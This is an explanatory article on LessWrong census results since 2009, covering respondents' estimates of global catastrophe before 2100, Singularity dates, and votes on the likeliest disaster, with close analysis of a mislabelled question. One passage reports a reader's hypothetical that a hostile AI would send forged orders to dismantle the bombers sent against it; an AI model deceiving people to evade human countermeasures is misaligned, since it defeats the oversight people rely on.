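# Rationalist survey estimates of catastrophe risk and Singularity dates since 2009

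## What are these surveys, and who answers them?

The LessWrong community survey, or census, is an online questionnaire for readers of LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning well and, increasingly, about artificial intelligence. It has run irregularly since 2009, twelve times so far, with between 61 and 3,083 respondents each time. Its organisers ask about age, work, religion and politics. In most years they also ask respondents to estimate how likely humanity is to reach 2100 without a global catastrophe, which catastrophe is most likely, and when the Singularity will come.

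The forum LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog on which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote about errors of judgement. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* describes both men as founders of a community that wants to apply rational thinking. *Open Thread Summer 2026* (2026), the forum's current page for introductions, still directs newcomers to a selection from the Sequences, a long series of essays Yudkowsky wrote in those years. "The rationalist community" is a looser name for the forum's readers and the blogs, podcasts and local meetup groups that formed around it.

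Two of the founders' concerns explain why the forum polls its readers about catastrophe. Yudkowsky had worked for years on the danger from AI smarter than people, and started LessWrong partly to bring more clear thinkers to the problem. The Sequences also teach that belief comes in degrees. A careful person should be able to give a claim a probability, and about 70% of the claims they rate at 70% should turn out true. Rationalists call this calibration. The surveys therefore ask for probabilities on many other subjects too, including alien life, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and whether a frozen corpse will ever be revived.

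Most censuses also include a calibration test. Respondents guess some fact, such as the year Edison patented the lightbulb, and then say how sure they are that they came close. In 2009 they were well calibrated, with an average confidence of 27% and a success rate of 30%. In 2012 the question was the birth year of Thomas Bayes, and people who were about 50% sure were right 17% of the time. One trivia question is weak evidence, but the 2012 result is a reason not to rely heavily on the same people's probabilities for events that nobody can check yet.

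### Twelve censuses in seventeen years

Scott Alexander, who now writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ran the first five censuses. Others then took over, most of them under forum usernames. The user Elo announced the 2016 census in *Lesswrong 2016 Survey* (2016), thanking a user called Namespace for help with the questionnaire and crediting Alexander's 2014 survey as its foundation. Screwtape, who also coordinates meetups for Astral Codex Ten readers, has organised the census since 2022. Dates and organisers below follow LessWrong's *Surveys*, the forum's index of survey posts. "All three" means the probability of a global catastrophe, the most likely catastrophe and the year of the Singularity.

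| Census | Organiser | Respondents | Forecasting questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Scott Alexander | 166 | All three; no published tally for the likeliest catastrophe |
| 2011 | Scott Alexander | 1,090 | All three |
| 2012 | Scott Alexander | 1,195 | All three; Singularity answers only in the raw data |
| 2013 | Scott Alexander | 1,636 | All three |
| 2014 | Scott Alexander | 1,503 | All three |
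| 2016 | Elo and Namespace | 3,083 | All three |
| 2017 | Namespace | about 300 | No results post in the index |
| 2020 | B Jacobs | 61 | Presented as a demographics survey |
| 2022 | Screwtape | 186 | Catastrophe probability and Singularity year |
| 2023 | Screwtape | 558 | Catastrophe probability and Singularity year, plus a year for AI that does experts' intellectual work |
| 2024 | Screwtape | 279 | Catastrophe probability and Singularity year |
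| 2025 | Screwtape | No published count | Drafted from the 2024 questions |

The 2022 census opened on 30 January 2023 and ran for 28 days, so its respondents answered after ChatGPT's release. Later organisers repeat the 2016 figure, but the Brain Preservation Foundation gives 2,565 respondents for the same census; the two counts may use different rules for half-finished forms. The 2016 organisers sought out what they called the diaspora, people who had drifted from the forum to other blogs and chat rooms, which probably explains much of the turnout. Screwtape blamed the fall to 279 respondents in 2024 on a busy December and less publicity.

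The most recent census has no published results. Screwtape opened it on 7 December 2025, planned to close it around 8 January 2026, and promised an analysis for late January, but LessWrong's index listed none as of June 2026. The index also listed no call for a 2026 census. The last three censuses all opened in the first week of December, so a 2026 census on the same schedule would not open until then.

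### Who fills them in

Respondents are self-selected. Anyone who sees the link can answer, and those who do are people with the patience for a very long form (Screwtape's plan for 2025 allowed for 95 questions). They need not be active on LessWrong. Scott Alexander's *2011 Survey Results* (2011) reports that 519 of the 1,090 respondents had ever posted there, and in 2024 a third had never written a comment. Screwtape acknowledges in *2022 Survey Results* (2023) that there is no proof that only LessWrong users took part, though an outsider who answered honestly would show up as having spent no time in the community.

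The typical respondent is a young man who works with computers. In 2009, 160 of the 166 respondents were men and the median age was 25. In 2024, 92% gave their sex at birth as male, the median age was 31, about half lived in the United States, and well over half worked or studied in some branch of computing. The share in AI itself rose from 4% in 2011 to 15% in 2024, so changes in the forecasts between those years may be due as much to different people answering as to people changing their minds. In 2024, roughly a quarter of respondents counted themselves members of the AI alignment community, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and more said they "sorta" belonged.

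Joke answers are a constant concern in an anonymous web survey. Since 2022 Screwtape has included one absurd statement among the probability questions to see how many people endorse it. In 2022 the highest probability anyone gave to shape-shifting reptiles secretly running the world was 7%. In 2023 two people out of 513 were almost certain that Barack Obama is a hippopotamus, and in 2024 nobody put the chance of a flat Earth above 4.2%. So few joke answers do little harm, provided the organiser summarises the results in a way that a few extreme answers can't distort.

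Respondents also sometimes misread the answer format. In 2011, Alexander could not tell whether a respondent who wrote ".01" meant 1% or 0.01%. Later forms include an instruction to answer in percentages, and the 2024 form also had a check question on the probability that a fair coin lands heads. Of 261 people, 255 wrote 50 and four wrote 0.5.

The public spreadsheets are incomplete because respondents can ask to keep their answers private, so figures recomputed from them may not match the published ones. In 2011, 160 of the 1,090 respondents did so, leaving 930 rows in the public data.

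### What the questions mean

The Singularity here means the point at which machines smarter than humans, able to design still better machines, make change too fast to foresee. The census question is simply "By what year do you think the Singularity will occur?", and respondents do not all have the same event in mind. When Alexander asked in 2009 whose version people favoured, 85 of the 114 with an opinion chose Yudkowsky's, in which an AI improves itself and rapidly surpasses everyone, and 29 chose Hanson's, in which the world economy jumps to a much faster rate of growth.

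In the census, a global catastrophe is an event before 2100 that kills more than 90% of humanity. The early forms asked for the probability that humanity makes it to 2100 without one. The years are easier to compare using the probability of a catastrophe, which is 100% minus that answer, so an answer of 80% means a catastrophe probability of 20%.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some permanent loss of humanity's potential. This differs from the risk of a global catastrophe, though people on the forum often use the terms interchangeably, and Alexander himself introduced the 2011 list of catastrophes as "possible existential risks". A plague that killed 95% of people would be a global catastrophe by the census definition, but the roughly 400 million survivors might rebuild. If AI took control permanently but left most people alive, that would be an existential disaster,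 but the census question would not count it. A respondent who feared that outcome most could therefore honestly report a low probability of catastrophe.

Unfriendly AI is the community's older name for a highly capable AI whose goals conflict with human survival or welfare. A polite system with no malice would still qualify if its goals left no room for people. Unfriendly AI was one of eight disasters on the 2012 list, alongside engineered and natural pandemics, nuclear war, environmental collapse, economic or political collapse, nanotechnology and an asteroid.

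Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, but every survey sets a different threshold for it. In 2023, Screwtape added a question about the year when AI can do the intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do. That is close to AGI, but many people expect the Singularity to come some years later, so an estimated date for one can't be used for the other.

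### Why the median and not the mean

Two common ways to summarize a few hundred answers are the mean, which is their sum divided by the number of answers, and the median, which is the middle answer when they are ranked from lowest to highest. For Singularity dates, the two give very different results.

In 2009 the mean answer was the year 9899 and the median was in the middle of 2067. Alexander blamed a single respondent who had written 100,000. That answer alone probably doesn't explain the mean, because among a hundred or so answers near 2100 it would raise the mean by only about a thousand years. Either other people also gave extreme dates, or the reported figure is missing a zero, since one answer of 1,000,000 among roughly 130 would produce a mean very close to 9899. In either case, a few extreme answers at most account for the high mean, so it is almost useless as a summary of the group's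 views.

Outliers also distorted the mean in 2022. The 135 people who named a year gave a mean of 9476 and a median of 2042.5. Screwtape then dropped three answers that were in the past or had more than four digits. The mean fell to 2059, while the median moved by six months.

Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so outliers distort their means less than they distort the means of dates, but the means can still mislead. In 2024, respondents gave a mean probability of 8.4% that some revealed religion is true, while the median was 0.0001%. Most respondents thought the idea close to impossible and a minority of believers pulled the mean up, so hardly anyone's own estimate was near 8.4%.

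Quartiles, the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranked list, show how much respondents disagree. For the Singularity question in 2022, after Screwtape's trimming, they were 2035 and 2060, so about a quarter of those who answered expected it by 2035 and another quarter expected it in 2060 or later. Because each respondent gave a single year, the quartiles don't measure how unsure any one of them felt.

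The median Singularity date leaves out people who skipped the question, who were 51 of 186 respondents in 2022. The question asks for a year, and someone who expects no Singularity has no sensible answer to give, so the published dates probably come from people somewhat more convinced that one will happen than census respondents as a whole.

### The neighbouring surveys

Respondents to the census are a small and unusual group, and three other surveys provide a comparison. The EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs repeatedly, covers people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Alexander polls the readers of Astral Codex Ten, many of whom also read LessWrong. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975 respondents, nearly twice as many as the largest census. The Expert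 Survey on Progress in AI, or ESPAI, goes to machine learning researchers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, its organisers have kept the questions almost identical between rounds so that they can measure changes over time.

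## How likely did respondents think a global catastrophe before 2100 was?

In every survey from 2009 to 2016, the median respondent put the chance of a global catastrophe before 2100 at 20%. In 2024 the median was 30%. The two figures are hard to compare because respondents used to be asked for the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, under a title that referred to the chance of one happening. Some of them probably gave the chance of a catastrophe instead.

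### What the question asks

The survey asks how likely it is that the human race "will make it to 2100 without any catastrophe", defined as an event that "wipes out more than 90% of humanity". Today that would mean more than about 7.2 billion deaths. The wording was the same in 2016 and 2023, and Scott Alexander's summaries of the earlier censuses describe the same question.

One person can give different probabilities for extinction, an existential catastrophe and a global catastrophe. For example, a respondent might sort everything that could happen by 2100 into five mutually exclusive outcomes.

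| Outcome by 2100 | Chance | Extinction? | Existential catastrophe? | Global catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 95% of people and the survivors rebuild | 15% | No | No | Yes |
| A disaster kills 95% of people and the survivors never rebuild | 2% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone dies | 3% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI takes permanent control and most people live | 5% | No | Yes | No |
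| None of these | 75% | No | No | No |

A respondent who thinks the probability of extinction is 3%, of an existential catastrophe 10% and of a global catastrophe 20% would write 80 on the census, which is their probability that no global catastrophe happens.

The gap would be much wider if the same person moved 30 points from the last row to the row on AI control. Their estimate of existential risk would be 40%, but they would still write 80.

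### The answers since 2009

Converting chances of survival into chances of catastrophe swaps the lower and upper quartiles. For example, if a quarter of respondents gave a 90% or higher chance of survival, a quarter put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or less. The figures below are percentages, with the mean first, then the lower quartile, median and upper quartile in brackets.

| Census | Answer as published | Catastrophe probability | Number of answers |
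|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 73.1 (median 80) | 26.9 (median 20) | Not published |
| 2011 | 67.6 (50, 80, 90) | 32.4 (10, 20, 50) | Not published |
| 2012 | 71.1 (55, 80, 90) | 28.9 (10, 20, 45) | 1,095 |
| 2013 | 72.9 (60, 80, 95) | 27.1 (5, 20, 40) | 1,502 |
| 2014 | 72.1 (55, 80, 90) | 27.9 (10, 20, 45) | 1,394 |
| 2016 | 76.3 (median 80) | 23.7 (median 20) | 1,455 |
| 2023, going by the text | 57.6 (30, 65, 80) | 42.4 (20, 35, 70) | 493 |
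| 2023, going by the title | 57.6 (30, 65, 80) | 57.6 (30, 65, 80) | 493 |
| 2024 | 38.7 (10, 30, 65.25) | 38.7 (10, 30, 65.25) | 236 |

The 2014 row comes from Alexander's *2014 Survey Results* (2015) and the 2016 row from Namespace's *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016). Dividing Namespace's reported sum of the answers by the reported mean gives 1,455 answers, fewer than half of the 3,083 people in the usual count for 2016. In 2012, 2013 and 2014, about 92% of respondents answered. The table has no rows for 2022 or for the unpublished 2025 census. The whole rise falls between the 2016 and 2023 rows.

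The median varied less than respondents' opinions did. People like round numbers, and 80 was the most common answer in 2016, so the median can stay at 80 while the answers on either side of it change. The mean risk ranged from 23.7% to 32.4%, with no clear trend. It was lowest in 2016, the year the census was also aimed at people who had left the forum.

### A title at odds with its text

The 2023 form titled the question "P(Global catastrophic risk)", where P stands for probability, but the text underneath asked for the chance of reaching 2100 without such a catastrophe. Someone who thought the risk was 20% would enter 80 if they read the text and 20 if they read only the title. Both answers appear in the same column of the spreadsheet, which doesn't show which question the respondent was answering.

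Respondents can reasonably skim this form. The question is in a long series with others such as "P(Aliens)" and "P(God)", whose titles are fair summaries of their text. Someone who has answered several of those correctly from the title alone has no warning that this question asks for the opposite of what its title suggests.

The 2023 question's heading contradicted its description, so the median answer of 65 meant a 35% risk if everyone followed the description and a 65% risk if everyone followed the heading. Screwtape noticed the contradiction while writing up the results and called it "unfortunate", especially because Screwtape wanted to repeat the question unchanged every year.

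In 2024, Screwtape put a capitalised "NOT" in front of "make it to 2100", so that the title and the text were both about the risk, and marked the question "fixed" in the results. But the new text contains a double negative, the chance of *not* getting to 2100 *without* a catastrophe. A reader complained in the thread announcing the census and suggested the better wording of simply asking for the probability of a catastrophe that kills 90% or more of humanity.

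The misleading label predates 2023. Screwtape mentions that an earlier title was "P(xrisk)", short for existential risk, which also refers to the danger. Alexander made clear in his write-ups for 2009, 2011 and 2012 that the numbers are survival odds, but in 2013 and 2014 he listed them as the probability of global catastrophic risk, with no note about the direction. A reader could easily take the 2014 entry, "P Global Catastrophic Risk 72.14", to mean that LessWrong's readers thought disaster more likely than not, when the figure is their estimate of the chance of avoiding it.

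### Which way did people answer?

Most respondents seem to have answered the question's text rather than its title. Alexander published the 2012 answers under the label "No catastrophic risk" and the 2014 answers under the opposite label, but the quartiles were 55, 80 and 90 in both years. If the typical respondent had switched to answering the title in between, the median estimate of risk would have risen from 20% to 80% in two years, and the matching quartiles would be a coincidence.

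The correlations are better evidence of a mislabelled column, because that would explain why they puzzled the organisers. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative one means that people who score high on one question tend to score low on the other. In *2014 Survey Results*, people with higher numbers for "global catastrophic risk" tended to agree less with the mission of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded to reduce the danger from advanced AI. The correlation was −0.17 across 1,359 people. They also tended to give less money to MIRI and its sister organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (−0.13 across 982 people). The organisers called the general pattern weird, as they had in 2013.

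This pattern is strange if the numbers are risks, since donors trying to prevent a catastrophe would be the ones who thought it least likely. If the numbers are survival odds, donors are more worried than everyone else. The correlations are weak, but they agree with a separate analysis from 2011. A reader commenting on *2011 Survey Results* scored 822 respondents by their karma (the forum's points for well-received posts), their reading of the Sequences and their time in the community. The more committed members gave lower odds of reaching 2100 safely.

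In 2013 the organisers explained a result that probably didn't exist. Respondents with high numbers in the catastrophe column were less likely to believe in a "great stagnation", the idea that innovation has slowed down. The organisers suggested that this was because catastrophes, like drugs that stop ageing, depend on new inventions. But if the column holds survival odds, people who doubted the stagnation were more optimistic about reaching 2100, and the explanation doesn't apply.

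Alexander may have misread the answers to his own question. In 2009 he found that people who thought alien life likely were also more likely to expect humanity to survive. In *2011 Survey Results* he wrote that people who believed in high existential risk were more likely to believe in aliens, and that he had found the same thing last time. One of these statements has the correlation backwards. The 2014 figures are consistent with the 2009 finding (belief in aliens had a correlation of 0.12 with the catastrophe column), so in 2011 he most likely read a column of survival odds as risks. If he confused the two, some respondents surely did as well.

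How many slipped in 2023? The 2024 answers allow a rough estimate. Call the true mean risk *r* and the share of people who answered the title *f*. Those who followed the text wrote, on average, 100 − *r*, and the others wrote *r*, so

mean answer = (1 − *f*)(100 − *r*) + *f* × *r*

If the 2023 respondents had the same mean estimate of the risk as those of 2024, 38.7%, then setting the left side to the 57.6 that Screwtape published gives an *f* of about 16%, or one person in six. This estimate is loose. If both groups were random draws from the same population, chance alone could explain a gap of this size between the two years, and the data would be consistent with anything from no misreading to nearly 40% of respondents misreading. The estimate also assumes that nobody's opinion changed in the twelve months between the surveys, and that careless readers hold the same views as careful ones.

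Even so, the title reading of 2023 doesn't seem to hold for the whole group, because it would mean the median risk estimate fell from 65% in December 2023 to 30% a year later. Under the text reading, it fell from 35% to 30%.

Screwtape has kept an ID key on the form that sometimes links the same person's answers across years, and 140 of the 2024 respondents had taken an earlier census. Comparing linked answers would be a much better test than this arithmetic. Someone who wrote 80 in 2023 and 20 in 2024 read the text correctly both times, while someone who wrote 20 in both years almost certainly answered the title in 2023.

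Respondents to the 2016 census may have seen the question without its title. Namespace's analysis gives only the question's full text, and the raw data has only numbered columns. If they saw no title, 2016 was the only early year in which the title could not have misled anyone. It was also the year with the lowest mean risk, which fits the formula, since every misreading pulls the group's mean towards 50. But the 2016 respondents were an unusually broad group, which could explain the low figure just as well.

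### Answers such as ".01"

Answers entered as fractions instead of percentages distort this question's results more than most others in the census. Someone who writes ".01" for the existence of God gives a probability close to zero whether they mean 1% or 0.01%. But someone who writes ".8" for humanity's survival means 80%, and the answer counts as 0.8% in the spreadsheet. Converting that to a probability of catastrophe gives 99.2% instead of 20%.

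The 2011 mean is the most likely to be distorted. Some entries were ambiguous, and Alexander also let Excel round everything to two decimal places. The reader who analysed 822 respondents left out anyone who answered in decimals or skipped all the probability questions. Since the public file has 930 rows, at most 108 people can have used decimals. If one answer in twenty was a decimal, that alone would explain why the 2011 mean for survival is 3.5 points below the 2012 mean, so decimals may well be the only reason for the bump at 2011 in the table.

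Some respondents still entered probabilities as fractions instead of percentages in 2014, though the problem was smaller. A reader checking the calibration questions in the *2014 Survey Results* data noticed that the worst scorers had often got the answers right but lost points for writing 1 or 0.99 when they meant near-certainty. Removing the 30 lowest scorers reversed the direction of a correlation between calibration and belief in the many-worlds interpretation, and Alexander deleted his passage on it as an artefact. If all 30 also answered the catastrophe question in fractions, they raised the mean risk for 2014 by about 1.5 percentage points but barely changed the median.

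Answers written as fractions instead of percentages can also create false correlations, because someone who writes 0.8 for survival and 0.9 for global warming appears to give both a probability below 1%. In 2014 the correlation between those two columns was 0.096, which could arise from one respondent in a hundred writing fractions, even if the opinions were unrelated. Fractions could also explain the correlation between survival and aliens. The negative correlations with MIRI's mission and with donations to MIRI are more reliable evidence, since fractions can't easily produce them.

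Since the 2024 repair, answers entered as fractions have made the risk look close to zero, so they now lower the mean instead of raising it. Eight people in 2023 and four in 2024 admitted they had not read the instructions, which would change the mean by at most one point in either year.

### How much do respondents disagree?

Respondents disagreed widely about the risk of a global catastrophe before 2100, and the published spread has grown. The middle half of estimates ranged from 10% to 45% in 2012 and from 10% to 65% in 2024.

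The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically fall from the mean, also rose. It was between 23 and 26 points in every early census that published one, then 32.9 in 2023 and 31.1 in 2024. Answers spread evenly from 0 to 100 would have a standard deviation of about 29, so more of the recent answers were towards the two ends than in an even spread.

Few respondents therefore gave answers close to the median of 30%, and LessWrong users had no shared estimate. It is also unclear how much thought respondents put into the extreme answers. After the first census, a reader complained that many people had put 99% or more on questions where they had no good information, and named the existential risk question as one of the worst cases.

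### Does the rise since 2012 survive the new wording?

The mean estimated risk rose from 28.9% in 2012 to 38.7% in 2024, and the median rose from 20% to 30%. Most of this increase is probably not due to chance. If both groups had been random samples, chance would very rarely produce so large a gap in the means. The lower quartile stayed at 10% while the upper quartile rose by 20 points, so the increase comes from the more worried half of the respondents.

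Misreading in 2012 can't have created this rise. As long as fewer than half of the respondents answered the question's title instead of its text, their mistakes pushed the 2012 figure up towards 50%, so the true mean that year was 28.9% or lower. If 10% of them misread the question, the formula gives a true mean of 23.6%, which makes the rise to 2024 larger. Answers entered as fractions instead of percentages would also have exaggerated the 2012 risk.

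The 2024 result is the least reliable because the question contained a double negative, which could have led people to write their survival odds out of habit, particularly the half of the sample who had taken the census before. If respondents in 2024 held exactly the same views as those in 2012, and nobody misread the question in 2012, 23% of the 2024 group would have had to answer it backwards to produce the published mean.

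The spread of answers gives some support to the explanation that some people misread the question. Someone who means 20% but writes 80% is 30 points from 50% either way, so misreading doesn't change the typical distance from 50%. The root mean square distance, computed from the published means and standard deviations, was 33 points in 2012, 34 in 2023 and 33 in 2024. Flipping about a quarter of the 2012 answers would therefore reproduce both the mean and the standard deviation of 2024. A real change of opinion could produce the same numbers if some people moved from around 20% to around 80%, but it would not have to.

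The 2023 results count against misreading as the explanation. That year's text was the same as in earlier years, and its title matches the label on the 2013 results, but the published mean for survival fell from 72.9 to 57.6. Misreading could account for that drop only if a third of the 2023 respondents answered the title instead of the text, when almost nobody did in 2013. It is hard to see why readers of the same question would have become so much more careless. If the share of misreaders was the same in both years, the true rise in estimated catastrophe risk was larger than the 15 points in the table, because a constant rate of misreading shrinks the difference between any two years.

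The rise is also more striking because the end date is fixed at 2100, so, as Screwtape points out, each year leaves less time for things to go wrong. If the risk is the same every year, a 20% estimate in late 2012 implies a yearly risk of about 1 in 390. At that rate, the estimate in December 2024 would have been about 17.5%. The actual median was 30%, which implies about 1 in 210 per year, nearly double the 2012 rate.

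A rise of about ten points since 2012 fits both the old and the new wording of the question. The rise could be a few points smaller if the double negative confused many people in 2024, or larger if the old title confused many in 2012, and the published summaries don't show which. Based on those summaries, the 65% median that the 2023 title seems to imply is almost certainly a misreading.

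## Which catastrophe did they think most likely, and where did AI rank?

An engineered pandemic came first in every census with published votes, from 2011 to 2016. Unfriendly AI came second in 2011 and 2014 and third in 2012, 2013 and 2016, never receiving more than about 18% of the votes. Yudkowsky had started the forum partly because of the danger from AI, so the result surprised some readers, who argued about what it meant.

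The 2012 survey asked which disaster was "most likely to wipe out greater than 90% of humanity" by 2100, and Namespace reused that wording in 2016. Respondents picked one disaster from a list of eight. The nanotechnology option included "grey goo", meaning tiny machines that copy themselves and consume everything around them. The 2016 tally also has an "Other" row. Some people had already written in their own answers in 2014, and Alexander quoted a few, including "Friendly AI" and Tumblr.

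### The votes

The table gives each disaster's number of votes, followed by its share of all votes counted that year. The counts come from *2011 Survey Results*, *2014 Survey Results* and *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*.

| Disaster | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 194 (19.7%) | 272 (25.0%) | 374 (24.8%) | 310 (22.4%) | 355 (22.5%) |
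| Unfriendly AI | 180 (18.3%) | 160 (14.7%) | 233 (15.4%) | 244 (17.6%) | 271 (17.2%) |
| Nuclear war | 151 (15.3%) | 155 (14.3%) | 210 (13.9%) | 239 (17.2%) | 326 (20.7%) |
| Environmental collapse | 145 (14.7%) | 171 (15.7%) | 251 (16.6%) | 218 (15.7%) | 252 (16.0%) |
| Economic or political collapse | 134 (13.6%) | 137 (12.6%) | 175 (11.6%) | 151 (10.9%) | 136 (8.6%) |
| Natural pandemic | 89 (9.0%) | 99 (9.1%) | 145 (9.6%) | 113 (8.2%) | 120 (7.6%) |
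| Asteroid | 46 (4.7%) | 43 (4.0%) | 65 (4.3%) | 64 (4.6%) | 64 (4.1%) |
| Nanotechnology | 46 (4.7%) | 49 (4.5%) | 57 (3.8%) | 47 (3.4%) | 18 (1.1%) |
| Other | – | – | – | – | 35 (2.2%) |
| Votes counted | 985 | 1,086 | 1,510 | 1,386 | 1,577 |

These shares differ from the published ones because until 2014 the organisers divided by roughly everyone who took the census, including people who skipped this question. The published figures for 2011 included engineered pandemics (17.8%), AI (16.5%), nuclear war (13.9%) and natural pandemics (8.2%). Those for 2012 included engineered pandemics (23%), environmental collapse (14.5%), AI (13.5%) and nuclear war (13.1%). The 2011 post also gives ecological collapse 12.3%, but 145 votes out of 1,090 is 13.3%. Economic and political collapse, the next item in the list, has the same 12.3% figure, so Alexander may have copied it by mistake.

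The choice of base matters most for the change from 2014 to 2016, because Namespace divided by the votes cast and then compared the results with Alexander's older percentages, which used a different base. That comparison shows AI up by 1 point, engineered pandemics up by 1.9 and environmental collapse up by 1.5. With the same base in both years, AI fell by 0.4 points and the other two barely changed. If "Other" votes are also excluded, AI's share is 17.6% in both years.

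Nuclear war did gain, by 3.4 points instead of the published 4.8. Namespace wondered whether new respondents or the geopolitical situation had caused the increase. New respondents can't be the whole explanation, because nuclear war had already gained 3.3 points between 2013 and 2014, before the organisers went looking for people who had left the forum. Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014 may have contributed. The share of votes for economic or political collapse fell from each census to the next, and nanotechnology received almost no votes by 2016.

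AI's rank means less than its share of the vote because the margins were small. In 2011 it was 14 votes behind engineered pandemics. In 2012 it was 11 behind environmental collapse and five ahead of nuclear war, and in 2014 it beat nuclear war for second place by five votes. Even if the respondents had been random samples of some larger population, chance could easily have reversed any of these rankings. The 55-vote gap between nuclear war and AI in 2016 is harder to attribute to chance. From 2012 on, AI is most safely described as one of three disasters competing for second place. Its share shows no trend and was highest in the first year.

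### What a first-place vote can show

Each respondent had one vote, so the table shows how many people thought each disaster the likeliest of the eight. It doesn't show how likely they thought it. Suppose ten respondents give these probabilities to four disasters before 2100:

| Respondents | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war | Environmental collapse | Unfriendly AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four people | 6% | 1% | 1% | 5% |
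| Three people | 1% | 6% | 1% | 5% |
| Two people | 1% | 1% | 6% | 5% |
| One person | 1% | 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Votes | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average probability | 3% | 2.5% | 2% | 7.5% |

AI gets the fewest votes but has the highest average estimate. Even without the one very worried person, the other nine give AI an average of 5% and engineered pandemics about 3%. Those nine people all rank AI second, and voting for one disaster doesn't capture second choices. The opposite could also happen if many people vote for a disaster they think is only slightly likelier than the rest.

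The 2014 votes for the most likely catastrophe can't establish whether respondents as a group thought AI or engineered pandemics more probable. Suppose every respondent had put the total probability of catastrophe at the median, 20%, and had divided it among the eight disasters. Anyone who voted for AI must have given it at least an eighth of the total, or 2.5%, and could have given it all 20%. Anyone who voted for something else could have given AI anything from zero to just under 10%. AI had 17.6% of the votes, so its average probability could have been anywhere from 0.4% to almost 12%. The same calculation for engineered pandemics gives a nearly identical range, from 0.6% to just over 12%.

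Respondents' estimates of the total chance of catastrophe differed widely, but each person had one vote, whether they put the chance at 1% or 90%. This may explain why about one voter in 23 chose an asteroid strike, even though impacts large enough to kill 90% of humanity are thought to be tens of millions of years apart. Some of these voters may have doubted that anything else on the list could kill so many people, in which case they were among the least worried respondents. Others may have misread the question or been joking. A better tally would weight each vote by that person's catastrophe probability, but the organisers didn't publish one.

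Economic or political collapse could plausibly cause great suffering, but it is hard to see how it would kill nine people in ten unless a war, famine or plague caused most of the deaths. It still got 9% to 14% of the votes, which suggests that some people chose the disaster they thought most likely to happen and paid little attention to the death toll. That would have lowered AI's share, because few people in those years would have picked AI as the most likely disaster of any size.

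### How the list affects the ranking

The gap between AI and first place also depends on the organisers' decision to list engineered and natural pandemics separately. In 2011 AI came second, 14 votes behind engineered pandemics. Combining the two pandemic options would leave AI second, but 103 votes behind their total of 283.

AI would have ranked first in 2014, without anyone changing their mind about it, if the survey had listed deliberate attacks and laboratory accidents separately and the 310 people who chose engineered pandemics had divided evenly between them. Each option would have had 155 votes, and AI had 244. The same even split would have put AI first in 2011, environmental collapse first in 2012 and 2013, and nuclear war first in 2016.

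The options also overlap. One reader of the 2013 results asked AI voters why they didn't consider nanotechnology or biotechnology much more dangerous, arguing that people could use advanced AI tools to master both well before anyone built a general intelligence. A respondent could reasonably have counted a plague designed with such a tool as either an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster, and the question included no rule for choosing between them.

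Another reader, replying to the part about nanotechnology, argued that runaway machines would probably need a particular fuel and stop when it ran out. If they did escape, a radio call could bring bombers to burn them. A hostile AI would have anticipated the bombers and sent forged orders to dismantle them for maintenance. The reply illustrates why some respondents ranked AI first. They saw it as an opponent, unlike the accidents and natural disasters on the list.

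Asking for a separate probability for each disaster avoids most of these problems. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) did this at an Oxford conference for their *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. The median participant thought an engineered pandemic was more likely than AI to kill a billion people, but that AI was more likely to cause extinction. The census threshold of 90% lies between a billion deaths and extinction, so small differences in how respondents imagined the death toll could have changed their votes.

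### The argument over AI's modest rank

One reader of the 2011 results thought they looked bad for MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, which focused on AI. About 38.5% of respondents had read at least three quarters of the Sequences, but only 16.5% chose AI as the most likely catastrophe. The reader wondered whether the issue was too hard for most people, whether the institute had explained it badly, or whether most respondents were right.

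The two percentages describe different groups, which weakens the comparison. The published figures don't show how many of the people who had read most of the Sequences chose AI. The share was probably above 16.5%, because more committed members chose AI more often than others.

Another reader noted the irony that if 83.5% had chosen AI, critics would have taken it as a sign of groupthink. A third reader had expected forum members to overestimate the danger, since it was part of why the forum existed, but thought this less likely after seeing the votes. That seems fair, because a community that had simply absorbed its founder's main worry would have produced a much higher figure. The votes can't rule out a milder bias, though. There was no comparable poll of people outside the forum, and 15% might still be several times the share among the general public.

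A related suspicion was that people in computing overrate AI because it is their subject. A reader checked this against the census and found that 14.4% of respondents in computing professions had named AI, compared with 13.5% of all respondents in the published 2012 results. Working with computers therefore made almost no difference. More of the computing group, 23.7%, named engineered pandemics. The check doesn't settle whether AI specialists overrate the risk, since only 39 respondents in 2012 worked in AI.

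Several readers objected that the vote didn't measure how much people worried about AI. One noted that someone who thought unfriendly AI a thousand times worse than nuclear war but half as likely would vote for nuclear war while worrying far more about AI. Another added that worry should also depend on whether anyone can do something about the risk and how much work others are already doing.

The deadline also affected the answers, because someone who expected no advanced AI before 2100 had no reason to name it, however dangerous they thought it would eventually be. This was a common view at the time. In 2011, a quarter of those who gave a date for the Singularity chose 2150 or later.

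Others defended the institute's work on different grounds, arguing that even if unfriendly AI were a minor risk, friendly AI might be the best protection against all the other risks. One reader replied that if friendly AI takes 50 years to build and some other disaster is likely within 10 or 20, people have to deal with that disaster directly.

The census has better evidence on whether respondents rejected the institute's cause. In 2014 Alexander asked them to rate their agreement with MIRI's mission from 1 to 5. The 1,412 answers had a mean of 3.90 and a median of 4, so at least half were 4 or 5. Fewer than one voter in five in the same census put AI first, so most respondents evidently saw no conflict between supporting work on AI risk and thinking another catastrophe more likely. They rated MIRI's effectiveness lower, with a mean of 3.23.

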